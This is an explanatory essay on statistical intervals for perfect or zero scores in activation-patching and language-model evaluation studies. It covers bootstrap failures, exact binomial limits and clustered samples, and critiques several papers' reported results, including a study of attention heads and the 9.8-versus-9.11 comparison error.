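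Gillibert and colleagues found what is probably an example in a published medical study, which reported one complication among 225 patients with lung clots whom it had classified as low-risk, with a 95% interval of 0% to 1.3%. The article didn't name its method, but the limits match the percentile bootstrap. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.01% to 2.4%, so its upper limit is nearly twice the published one. For a second group, with two complications among 46 patients, the article gave an upper limit of 10.9%, compared with 14.8% for Clopper-Pearson.

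### Ratios with a zero in the denominator

Many results in patching studies are ratios. A recovery fraction, for example, is the change that the patch produced divided by the gap between the working run and the failing run:

recovery = (patched − failing) / (working − failing)

If the average gap is small, it can be close to zero in some resamples, and the fraction then becomes very large or changes sign.

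A ratio of counts can have a denominator of zero. Suppose that a targeted patch succeeds on 20 of 50 prompts and a random patch on 1 of 50, so the targeted patch works 20 times as often. About 36% of the resamples from the random patch contain no successes, which makes the ratio infinite. If the researcher keeps these resamples, the upper limit of the interval is also infinite. Deleting them lowers the limit to 26, because they have the largest ratios. If the random patch had failed on all 50 prompts, every resample would have a denominator of zero and the bootstrap would give no interval.

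Deleting undefined replicates can also hide a boundary result. Suppose damaging a component breaks the answers to 3 of 50 prompts and a patch restores all three. About 4.5% of resamples contain none of the three, so their recovery rate is 0 divided by 0. In all the others, the rate is 100%. A program that drops the undefined replicates without warning prints an interval of 100% to 100%, and a reader may not notice that it is based on only three prompts. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 3 of 3 is 29% to 100%.

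Climate scientists have the same difficulty when they estimate how much human emissions have changed the risk of extreme weather. They run a climate model many times with today's emissions and many times without them, then divide the frequency of extreme events in the first set of runs by the frequency in the second. If the event never occurs in the runs without emissions, the denominator is zero. Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2018), in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*, write that removing bootstrap resamples with an undefined ratio "has no clear justification". They tested ten methods on 100 combinations of sample size, event probability and risk ratio, with 5,000 simulated datasets for each, and found serious drawbacks in every version of the bootstrap. Methods that, like Wilson's, keep every candidate value that a hypothesis test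 does not reject performed better, and can give a lower bound for the ratio even when the denominator is zero.

### Adding one success and one failure

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) measured how much these problems matter for small samples with high success rates. The study is about text classifiers, but the calculations apply to any success rate. Anglin drew random samples of 10 to 250 trials with true rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, computed several intervals for each sample, and counted how often they contained the true rate. Each bootstrap interval used 2,000 resamples.

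When the true rate was 95%, the percentile bootstrap interval covered it in 38.1% of simulations with 10 trials and 66% with 20. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from perfect samples, in which every trial succeeds. With 10 trials, this happens with probability 0.95^10, or 59.9%, and the bootstrap then returns [100%, 100%], which misses the true rate. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 40.1% with 10 trials or 64.2% with 20. The simulated 66% is slightly higher because of random simulation error. The probability of a perfect sample falls below 5% only with 59 or more trials. Most of the intervals that missed were too high, with a lower limit above the true rate.

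BCa did better but still fell short with fewer than about 50 trials when the true rate was 90%, and with fewer than about 75 when it was 95%.

To fix this, Anglin adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, then resamples all n + 2 results. The idea comes from the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two of each. In the simulations, the intervals had at least 95% coverage for every rate and sample size, and they were narrower than BCa intervals.

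For 0 of 50, the list now contains 51 zeros and a single 1. Each resample draws 52 results, and the chance of drawing the 1 on any draw is 1/52:

| Successes in the resample | Success rate | Share of resamples | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| 1 | 1.92% | 37.1% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 3.85% | 18.6% | 92.1% |
| 3 | 5.77% | 6.1% | 98.2% |

The cumulative probability passes 97.5% at three successes, so the interval for 0 of 50 is 0% to 5.77%. For 50 of 50, it is 94.23% to 100%. The upper limit after 0 of n is 3/(n + 2) for any sample of 10 or more, which is close to the 3/n given by the rule of three. The 5.77% limit is therefore close to the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit of 5.82% and well below the two-sided limit of 7.11%, even though the researcher asked for a two-sided interval.

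The close match is partly luck, because the replicates can take only a few values. At the 99% level, the upper limit moves to four successes, or 7.7%, while the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is 10.1%.

The extra trials also add an assumption, because they pull the estimate towards 50% with the weight of two trials. The centre moves from 0 to 1/52, or 1.9%, the same as in a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior. The pull is weak with 50 trials but strong with three, where a perfect score becomes 4 of 5. Since the 50 real results are identical, all of the interval's width comes from variation in how many times each resample includes the imaginary success.

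Adding more imaginary trials is not safer. With two successes and two failures added, the upper limit was sometimes too low when the true rate was high. For example, 8 successes in 10 trials give an upper limit of 13/14, or 92.9%, which excludes a true rate of 95%. Where the adjustment is applied also matters. Wang and colleagues examined a version that moves the observed rate to the midpoint of Wilson's interval, draws new counts at that rate and shifts every replicate in the same way. For 0 of 50, this gives an interval of 3.6% to 12.9%, which excludes every rate below 3.6%, including the observed one. This version's coverage still falls to zero near the boundary.

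A plain success rate has an exact formula, so there is little reason to repair the bootstrap for it. Anglin prefers the Agresti-Coull interval for success rates and recommends the adjusted bootstrap for measures without a simple formula. The main example is F1, which combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. For F1, the adjustment adds one imaginary case to each of the four combinations of true and predicted category. In simulations where 10% of texts were positive, the ordinary percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 texts, while the adjusted interval almost always had 95% coverage.

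### A safety condition that could not fail

A zero-width interval does more harm when a decision depends on it. Li and Li (2026) describe such a case from their own work in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*. They study language models that can use tools, such as a flight search. The model must choose whether to call the tool, ask the user for more information, answer directly or decline. Li and Li try to correct wrong choices by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations at one layer. The statistical question is the same as in activation patching, although the method is different.

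Their method, SAKIKO, runs a small classifier on the model's activations to flag prompts on which the model seems to be making a particular mistake, and adds the vector only on those prompts. Li and Li then check what each changed decision became and whether the intervention damaged correct decisions. They call a correction a repair only if it meets ten conditions, which they set before opening the test data.

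Two of the conditions limit damage. The intervention may break at most 5% of previously correct decisions, and the upper limit of a 95% bootstrap interval for that share must also be at most 5%. The second condition is meant to stop a small sample from passing by luck.

Li and Li wanted to correct cases where a model called a tool when it should have declined. In their test, Qwen3-8B, an open model, made this mistake on 87 prompts, and the classifier flagged 72 of them. The intervention led to the right choice on 38 of the flagged prompts, moved 14 to a different wrong choice and left 20 unchanged. It made none of the model's 211 correct decisions wrong.

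None of the 211 decisions were broken, so none of the 10,000 bootstrap resamples contained a broken decision, and the upper limit was 0. Li and Li point out that the condition "cannot fail" when no decisions are broken. It would also have passed with 0 of 5. They therefore also calculated the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which is 1.41%. This is below 5%, so the verdict did not change, and Qwen3-8B met all ten conditions.

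The same bootstrap worked properly for results further from 0% or 100%. One condition required more than half of the changed decisions to end up right and the lower limit of the interval to exceed 50%. Qwen3-8B met it with 38 of 52, or 73%, and an interval of 60% to 85%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had 37 of 64, or 58%, but its interval of 46% to 70% extended below 50%, so Li and Li did not call the correction a repair. They also did not call it a repair in a third model, Gemma-2-9B, for similar reasons.

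The 1.41% limit has its own weakness, which Li and Li also report. The classifier flagged only 6 of the 211 correct decisions, so the other 205 never received the vector and the intervention could not have broken them. The limit is valid for the share of all correct decisions that the whole system breaks. For decisions that receive the vector, the result is 0 of 6, and the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 39.3%. A condition based on the bootstrap would also have passed on those six, with an upper limit of 0.

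Some evidence suggests that this distinction matters. When Li and Li removed the classifier and applied the vector more widely in Qwen3-8B, the vector made 29 of 176 correct decisions (16.5%) incorrect. In an earlier experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a different intervention did the same to 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to.

Li and Li kept their original conditions after seeing the results, but they described a better test, which would count only the decisions that receive the vector and use an exact upper limit. Showing that the share of broken decisions is below 5% would then take at least 59 such decisions if none break, 93 if one breaks and 124 if two do. In Anglin's simulations with a true rate of 95%, 59 is also the sample size at which perfect samples first become rarer than 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The three models had 6, 50 and 11 decisions that received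 the vector, so even Qwen3-8B would have failed this stricter test.

### Printed intervals of 0 to 0

Zero-width intervals also appear in published papers. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether six models that process images and text seek more evidence when they need it. Each problem shows a measurement, such as how far a block slid, and asks about a new trial. The model can answer at once or choose another experiment. Saha and colleagues built 144 families of related problems and resampled whole families 2,000 times, because results within a family are not independent.

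When it had to respond without reasoning first, Pixtral, one of the models, chose the right experiment in none of the 288 decisions that needed one. The table gives its score as 0.0 [0.0, 0.0]. A warning that such an interval is "a degenerate empirical bootstrap result, not certainty that the population rate is zero" appears in an appendix, where readers who look only at the table will not see it. The table could have reported the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which is 0% to 2.5% for 0 of 144 if each family counts as a single trial.

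Another table gives 100.0 [100.0, 100.0] for how often Pixtral chose the property it already knew when it decided to measure one of two properties. It made only 14 such choices. Some of them may come from the same family, but even if all 14 were independent, the Clopper-Pearson interval would be 77% to 100%.

Pixtral had enough evidence to answer in 50.0% of decisions, and the interval for this share also has zero width, [50.0, 50.0]. In every family, two of the four decisions need no further experiment and two do. Pixtral always answered at once or repeated a measurement it already had, so it had enough evidence in exactly half of the decisions in each family. The bootstrap returns an interval of zero width whenever all the resampled units have the same score, whether that score is 0%, 50% or 100%.

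## What is uncertain if the model is deterministic?

Whether a score of 50 of 50 needs a confidence interval depends on which prompts it describes. Repeating a greedy trial adds no information, so a researcher could argue that the score is exact and needs no interval. That can be right if the score describes only the tested prompts, or a domain small enough to test completely. Other researchers use greedy decoding and still report intervals, which can be right if the score describes a larger pool that the prompts came from.

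### Exact scores on a fixed set

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) chose not to report error bars in *PatchBench* and gave a clear reason. They tested four ways of repairing jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to provide harmful help. They call the repairs activation patching, although the methods add a vector to an activation instead of copying in an activation from another run. For each model, they collected 50 prompts that had produced harmful help. A second model, Mistral Large, wrote 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless ones for each prompt. A good repair makes the model refuse all 1,000 harmful prompts and still answer the 500 harmless ones.

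The prompts, scoring and greedy decoding are all fixed, so running the evaluation again would give the same percentages. Canesse and colleagues therefore correctly call their results exact scores on this evaluation set. For example, one method, AlphaSteer, made Mistral-7B refuse 73.2% of the 1,000 harmful prompts. That figure has no sampling error as a description of those prompts. It contains some scoring errors, because the classifier that labels refusals agreed with human judges on only 92.6% of a sample of 202 responses, but a confidence interval over prompts would not correct for them.

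The scores are less certain as estimates of how the repairs work on other prompts, which is what most readers will want to know. When Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write new variants of the same jailbreaks, AlphaSteer's score on Mistral-7B rose from 73.2% to 82.6%, overtaking a competing method, AdaSteer, which went from 77.2% to 75.8%. Some of the change may come from systematic differences between GPT-4o and the original writer rather than from chance. The ranking of the methods by their average score over four models stayed the same.

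An interval calculated from the 50 original jailbreaks would not apply to jailbreaks in general either, because Canesse and colleagues hand-picked them as the most serious failures. A confidence interval describes a larger set only if the researcher drew the tested cases from it at random, or in a way that resembles a random draw.

### Samples from a larger pool

*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) also sets the temperature to 0 but reports Wilson intervals. It tests whether models can write Markdown without breaking the markers that open and close a code block. Lee and Kang drew 180 tasks at random from a larger collection, 15 for each of 12 programming languages and file formats, and inserted each task into 12 prompt templates. With the templates that told the model to wrap its whole answer in a code block, many models broke the markers on all 180 tasks, and the reported interval is 97.9% to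 100%.

The researchers describe the intervals as uncertainty "over prompt instances". A model that failed on all 180 tasks would fail on them again, but the researchers could have drawn 180 other tasks, and the interval reflects the uncertainty from that draw. It doesn't cover other ways of wording the instruction, because each result comes from a single template. The templates were also tested on the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be unusually hard, all 12 failure rates will tend to be too high.

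*TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) applies the same reasoning to maths and science problems. The researchers rewrote each problem in six emotional tones without changing the numbers and measured how much accuracy fell. Since greedy decoding leaves no variation between runs, they resampled the problems. On 400 maths problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.0% to 80.9%, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 2.2 to 8.0 points for the drop. The interval helps readers judge whether the drop would appear on other problems of this kind.

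Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the theory behind such intervals. He treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The variance of the average score then has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

The variance within a question comes from random sampling of the answer. Greedy decoding eliminates this variance but can increase the variance between questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. If the model samples one answer to each question, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within a question averages 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Under greedy decoding, every probability above one half becomes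 1 and every probability below it becomes 0, so the variance between questions alone is 1/4, and the uncertainty about the model's average score is the same as before.

### Domains with few or no untested cases

Some experiments have no pool of similar prompts to draw from. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) studies how a model reacts to the number of times a symbol appears. Its prompts contain 200 symbols, some B and the rest C, followed by 50 copies of A. In one condition all the Bs come first, so only one prompt with 150 Bs is possible. In another, the Bs and Cs are in random order, and the number of possible prompts is enormous.

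Li and colleagues use these prompts to compare two methods for finding the attention heads (small components that move information between token positions) that respond to the counts. Their own method scored 0.039 higher than the alternative in the random-order condition, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.065. It scored 0.030 higher in a condition where all the Cs come first, but there they print a dash instead of an interval and add that a dash "does not denote zero uncertainty". Their test batches in such conditions contain many copies of the same prompt. A bootstrap over the copies would have given an interval of zero width, but copies provide no information about other prompts.

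If a claim concerns only that one prompt, one test settles it. A claim about a whole domain is likewise settled once a researcher has tested every input in it. The toy network mentioned earlier has 16 ordered pairs of inputs. If a patch works on all 16, its success rate in that domain is 100%, and an interval from 100% to 100% is correct.

Testing most of a small domain also leaves less uncertainty than the binomial formulas give. Suppose a researcher picks 12 of the 16 pairs at random and the patch works on all of them. If two of the 16 pairs fail, she had a 5% chance of missing both, and if three fail, she had only a 0.7% chance of missing all three. The 2.5% cut-off of the Clopper-Pearson interval therefore rules out three or more failures, so the upper limit on the failure rate is two in 16, or 12.5%. The binomial formula gives 26.5% for 12 trials because it assumes that the untested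 cases are unlimited. For a language model, the untested cases are practically unlimited, so the correction makes no difference.

### What an interval can be about

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its checklist to state which "factors of variability" their error bars capture. The checklist's examples, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), include the split between training and test data and a model's random starting values. In a patching experiment, the factors that the error bars capture depend on the sampling unit, which is whatever the researcher draws anew for each trial.

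| Sampling unit | What an interval over it describes | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | The same trial, run again | Greedy runs are identical apart from rounding errors |
| Prompt | Other prompts from the same source | Prompts often share a template or a topic |
| Template | Other wordings of the task | Many studies use only a few templates |
| Donor | Activations copied from other donor runs | One donor may serve many recipients |
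| Position | Other places in the text | The task may have only a few positions |
| Training seed | The same kind of model, trained again from other random starting values | Training is expensive, so there is often only one |
| Model | Other models | Researchers choose models by availability, not at random |

An experiment can sample many units of one kind and only one of another. Suppose a researcher copies one donor activation into 50 recipient prompts in one model, and all 50 patches work. The Clopper-Pearson interval for recipient prompts is 92.9% to 100%. For donors and for models, she has only 1 success in 1 trial, so each interval is 2.5% to 100%. Thavarasa and Sukumar's perfect scores on the dog-and-cat rule came from three models, which would give an interval of 29% to 100% even if they had picked the models at random.

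Pooling models can make an interval look much more precise than it is. Lee and Kang combine 19,128 answers from nine models and report that 38.0% had correct content but broken markers, with an interval of 37.3% to 38.7%. The rates for the individual models run from 1.4% to 73.8%, so there is no reason to expect a tenth model's rate to be near 38%.

Repeat runs are a useful unit if the procedure itself has a random step. To test whether their search would find equally influential heads in data without a real pattern, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels at random 99 times and repeated the search each time. None of the shuffled searches scored as high as the real one. Each shuffle was a new random draw, so they could apply the binomial model to 0 of 99. Their Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance that a shuffled search reaches the real score is 0% to 3.7%.

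### Over a million trials and ten positions

The choice of unit has a very large effect in a study by Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They added a vector that represents a concept, such as an English noun, to a model's activations at one of ten positions in the prompt. The model had to name the position or answer "none". They found one group of attention heads that influences whether the model reports a change and another that influences which position it names.

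To separate the two roles, they patched the two groups from different donor runs, with the vector at one position in the first group's run and at another in the second group's run. Gemma-3-12B named the second group's position in 40.1% of 1.62 million trials (100 concepts × 30 prompts × 90 ordered pairs of positions × 6 sets of labels). The Wilson interval is 40.0% to 40.1%. Zou and colleagues also ran a bootstrap that resamples the ten source positions of the first group and keeps all the trials from each position together. The resulting interval is 31.0% to 47.4%, more than 100 times as wide.

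The Wilson interval would be appropriate for 1.62 million unrelated trials, but these trials reuse the same concepts, prompts and positions. The bootstrap is more realistic, but it includes uncertainty from sampling positions, which matters only to readers who regard the ten positions as examples of positions in general. Positions add no sampling uncertainty to a claim about this task, because it has only ten and Zou and colleagues tested them all. Neither interval measures how much the rate would change with 100 other concepts or 30 other prompts.

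Zou and colleagues did count the unmodified runs correctly. Without an added vector, the result doesn't depend on the concept or its position, so each set of labels provides only 30 different runs. With one set of labels, Gemma-3-12B correctly answered "none" in all 30, which gives a Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100%. If Zou and colleagues had counted each run again for every combination of concept and position, they would have had 30,000 of 30,000 and an interval of 99.99% to 100% from the same 30 runs.

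### The effective sample size

In most patching studies, the trials are neither fully independent nor exact copies of one another. Twenty variants of one prompt differ, but the patch will often work on all of them or on none. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that accounts for the similarity within clusters.

For clusters of equal size, the adjustment reduces to a short formula. Suppose that n trials come in clusters of m and that any two trials in the same cluster have correlation r. A single trial has variance v = p(1 − p). The sum of all the trials has variance n · v, plus r · v for every ordered pair of trials in the same cluster. There are n(m − 1) such pairs. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the success rate:

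v · (1 + (m − 1)r) / n

Independent trials would have a variance of v divided by their number. The clustered data are therefore worth this many independent trials:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The effective sample size is n when r = 0 and n/m, the number of clusters, when r = 1. If a researcher runs one greedy trial 1,000 times, then m = 1,000 and r = 1, so the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 999) = 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials is 99.6% to 100%, but the correct interval here is the one for 1 success in 1 trial, which is 2.5% to 100%.

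Real evaluations lie in between. Miller analysed a maths benchmark with 250 problems, each in ten languages, and found that the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. The variance was therefore about 3.5 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

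The next table applies the formula to 1,000 trials in 50 clusters of 20, assuming that none failed. The harmful prompts in *PatchBench* have this layout.

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 50 | 7.1% |

The two middle rows are approximate, because the formula adjusts the variance of the success rate and not the probability of a perfect score.

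Adding trials to existing clusters soon stops helping, because the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by r as m grows. With 50 clusters and a correlation of 0.5, it can never exceed 100. The position bootstrap interval of Zou and colleagues is about as wide as a binomial interval from 137 independent trials. With ten positions and 162,000 trials at each, a correlation of only 0.07 would give that effective sample size.

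Ignoring clusters can also make weak evidence look strong. Dokme and colleagues report that emotional wording lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on 200 science questions by 3.4 points, with a bootstrap interval of 0.1 to 6.7 points and a p-value below 0.001 from McNemar's test. The test uses the statistic (a − b)²/(a + b), where a is the number of questions the model got right only with the original wording and b is the number it got right only with the emotional wording. A drop of 3.4 points is a net loss of 6.8 questions in 200, so the statistic could be at most 6.8 and the p-value at least 0.009. Dokme and colleagues probably counted the six emotional versions of each question as separate pairs, which makes 1,200 pairs from 200 questions.

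### A perfect score contains no information about r

If some trials succeed and others fail, a researcher can estimate the correlation r by checking whether the failures are concentrated in a few clusters or spread evenly. If every trial succeeds, the estimate is undefined, because it is a covariance divided by a variance and both are zero.

Suppose a patch fails on 2% of prompts, and a researcher runs 1,000 trials in 50 clusters of 20. If the failures are scattered at random, she will get a perfect score in about two of every billion experiments. If the patch always fails on whole clusters, that rises to 36% of experiments. A score of 1,000 out of 1,000 is therefore overwhelming evidence against a 2% failure rate in the first case and hardly any evidence in the second, and she can't tell from the score alone which case she is in.

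Clustered standard errors don't help. Miller's formula starts with the ordinary variance and adds a product for each pair of trials in the same cluster:

(score of trial i − average score) · (score of trial j − average score)

With a perfect score, every trial's score equals the average, so the ordinary variance and every product of deviations from the average are zero. The clustered interval therefore has zero width, like the Wald interval.

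Even when accuracy is not close to 0% or 100%, standard errors of this type need a lot of data. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the resulting error bars are usually far too small on small, specialised benchmarks, and advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred examples. In a clustered experiment, the number of clusters should meet this threshold, because 1,000 trials in 50 clusters provide only 50 independent observations.

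A researcher with a perfect score can estimate r from similar experiments with mixed results, such as patches at other layers on the same prompts. This assumes that failures cluster in the same way at each layer, which she can't check at the layer with no failures. She can also avoid estimating r by scoring whole clusters. A cluster counts as a success only if all its trials succeed, so 1,000 of 1,000 becomes 50 of 50, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the share of clusters with any failure is 7.1%. The failure rate for single trials can't be higher than that share, so the limit holds for any value of r if the clusters are independent. If r is small, the interval is wider than necessary.

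### Rounding errors

Greedy runs can differ through rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can change with the type of graphics card, the software version and the number of requests a server processes together.

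The resulting differences in the logits are tiny, but they can change the answer if two tokens are almost tied. In a long answer, one different token can change everything after it. Lee and Kang write that the outputs of their open models are deterministic up to floating-point precision and therefore don't depend on the graphics card. This is likely true for most prompts, but determinism up to floating-point precision doesn't guarantee it when two tokens are almost tied.

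Li and colleagues are more careful and never pool results from different hardware or numerical precision as repetitions of one experiment. Before they reuse older measurements on a new system, they rerun 12 stored cases and require the difference between the two answer logits to agree within 0.002 on every example. If a discrepancy exceeds 0.01, they do not reuse the measurements.

An interval over prompts does not cover this source of error, and rerunning the same 50 prompts on a second machine does not turn them into 100 trials. The logits show whether rounding could change the score. An error of 0.002 can't change it if the predicted answer leads by at least 2 logits in all 50 trials, but if the lead is only 0.001 in one of them, the score on another machine might be 49 of 50.

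## Does a repair that works 1,000 times out of 1,000 show how it works?

When asked which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, some language models wrongly answer 9.11. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied this mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model answered wrongly when the question came in its chat format, which puts special markers around the user's message, but correctly when the same question came as plain text followed by the word "Answer".

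Sandoval used the plain prompt as the donor and the chat prompt as the recipient. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention part with 32 heads and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Copying the attention part of layer 10 into the chat run corrected the answer in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. Sandoval then copied only some of the heads, or only part of the attention pattern, and reported nothing but boundary results:

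| Copied at layer 10 | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| The whole attention part | 100% |
| Any 8 or more of the 16 even-numbered heads | 100% |
| 7 or fewer even-numbered heads | 0% |
| Any combination of odd-numbered heads | 0% |
| At least 60% of the attention pattern | 100% |
| Less than 60% of the attention pattern | 0% |

Sandoval concludes from these results that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison, that odd-numbered heads do something else, and that the repair needs exactly eight even heads. No revision or replication seems to have appeared since August 2025. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a news item from Sandoval's university, presents the explanation as fact and also claims a "60% accuracy improvement". In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that the patch has to replace.

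### One prompt, 1,000 times

For 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 99.63% and the Wilson interval at 99.62%. The reported 99.7% matches the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, 99.70%, and the rule of three. Sandoval also lists a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples among the settings, but that would have given an interval of 100% to 100%. The choice of formula changes the lower limit by less than a tenth of a percentage point and matters far less than whether the 1,000 trials differ from one another.

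The 1,000 trials almost certainly don't use 1,000 different prompts. Sandoval uses greedy decoding, a fixed random seed and one prompt at a time. The prompt templates in the appendix all ask about 9.8 and 9.11, in that order. Sandoval also reports 500 trials for each of several number pairs, and a handful of templates could produce that many only by repeating prompts.

Rounding could in principle make identical prompts give different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, usually attributes such differences to variation in the number of requests a server processes at once. On one graphics card with the same data, a large matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. Sandoval always processed one prompt at a time, which rules out variation in the number of requests.

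The effective sample size for prompts is therefore 1, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 of 1 is 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval assumes that Sandoval drew the prompt at random, but it is a famous example of the mistake.

The paper's power calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Sandoval reports more than 99.9% power to detect a 1% deviation from perfect success. That is correct for 1,000 independent trials, because a patch that fails on 1% of prompts would succeed on all 1,000 only about once in 23,000 experiments. But a researcher who draws one prompt and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure.

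The experiment shows that something in the copied activations is sufficient to correct the model's answer to the tested prompt. The model answers wrongly without the patch, correctly with the attention part of layer 10 patched, and wrongly again with only the odd-numbered heads patched. Under greedy decoding, one run of each condition is enough to establish this, and the contrast could not be larger. Sandoval also published the prompts and settings in enough detail for readers to work out what the 1,000 trials were.

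### An error rate of 95%

Sandoval gives the error rate in the chat format as 95% in one place and 100% in another. The 95% figure doesn't fit this account, because identical greedy runs of one prompt can only give an error rate of 0% or 100%. Something must have varied between the runs that gave 95%.

A comparison of six models has the same problem. Sandoval writes that each model answered the same prompt 10 times at temperature 0, but the reported error rates include 5%, 25%, 85% and 95%, and ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit the 20 runs Sandoval used in a different experiment. Rates such as 60% and 70% also suggest that the models sampled their answers at random or that the prompts differed.

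If the 1,000 repair trials did use random sampling, the interval of 99.6% to 100% would be a valid estimate of how often the repaired model answers this prompt correctly when rerun. It would not measure accuracy on other prompts. Testing different wordings of the question would give better evidence, but the paper would then need to report how many wordings it used and how often each one occurred.

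### Five number pairs

Sandoval also tried the patch on five pairs of numbers, with 500 trials for each, and calls it successful on 80% of them. But only two of the pairs showed the mistake, and the patch repaired one of those two. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 of 2 is 1.3% to 98.7%.

The 80% therefore includes three pairs that the model already compared correctly. Those pairs can show whether the patch does damage, but not whether it repairs anything. All three stayed correct after patching, which gives an interval of 29% to 100% for how often the patch preserves a correct comparison.

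The repaired pair seems to be 9.8 and 9.11, the same pair on which Sandoval found the patch. If so, the patch has been tested on only one new failing pair, 10.9 and 10.11, and it didn't fix that one. Sandoval suspects that the way the model splits numbers into tokens is responsible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this kind of mistake in general to tokenization. The model receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and compares the 11 with the last token of the other number. Tokenization can't fully explain the mistake here, because the model answers correctly when the plain prompt contains the same numbers, but it could affect which pairs a patch repairs.

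A better test would start with several hundred random pairs and keep those the model gets wrong in the chat format. The researcher would use some of these to find the patch, then test it once on each of the rest. If the patch repaired 59 of 59 new pairs, the one-sided lower limit would be 95%. That would be much stronger evidence than 1,000 repetitions of one pair.

### Statements that conflict

Some of the reported results contradict each other. In one place, single even-numbered heads repair the answer in 100% of trials, and in another they do so in 0%. Sandoval gives 50 trials for each combination of heads, which would make the Clopper-Pearson intervals 92.9% to 100% and 0% to 7.1%. Both intervals look precise, even though at least one of the two results must be wrong or refer to a different experiment.

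Sandoval also writes both that the repair needs all 32 heads and that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. The abstract calls the first requirement only "apparent", so the later result may be meant to replace it, but the paper still includes both claims.

The prompts are a more serious problem, because they determine which run is the donor. In one appendix, the question with "Q:" before it and "A:" after it is the format that always succeeds, but in the instructions for reproducing the study, nearly the same text is a format that always fails. The only visible difference is a line break before the "A:". The line break may reverse the answer, or Sandoval may have mislabelled one of the prompts. Someone repeating the experiment would first have to find out which.

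It is also unclear what the patch copied, because Sandoval describes replacing the attention head's pattern in some passages and its output in others. The pattern sets how much each position reads from each earlier one, and the output is the information the head then writes. Replacing the pattern only changes where the head reads from within the chat run, while replacing the output brings in information from the plain run, possibly including the answer.

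Sandoval matched the two prompts by position number, counting from the start. The chat prompt begins with extra markers, so its question starts a few tokens later. The patch therefore moves what the donor run computed at "9.8" to a different word in the recipient run. A patch can still work despite this mismatch, but it is harder to argue that each head received its own part of a comparison. Repeating the experiment with matching words lined up would show whether the offset matters.

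### Do the even heads compare numbers?

Nothing in the model's design distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones. Swapping heads 4 and 5 of a layer, together with their weights, would not change the function the model computes. If training had placed 16 useful heads at random among the 32 positions, the chance of all 16 being even-numbered would be about 1 in 600 million. A mistake in the code that selects the heads seems more likely to me.

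Swapping the weights of even- and odd-numbered heads would test this with little compute. The ability to repair the answer would move with the weights if it belongs to the heads, and stay at the even-numbered positions if the code produces it.

Earlier work on this model family gives little reason to expect such a clean division. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* repeated a study of how models handle facts that conflict with the prompt. It confirmed specialized heads in two older models but found much less specialization in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was different, so this doesn't refute Sandoval's claim.

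The claim that the heads *compare* numbers needs separate evidence. In Sandoval's main experiment, the donor and recipient prompts contain the same two numbers, so several explanations predict the same repaired answer. The heads might carry the result of a comparison, the word "9.8", or only a signal that the prompt is in plain format, with later layers doing the comparison.

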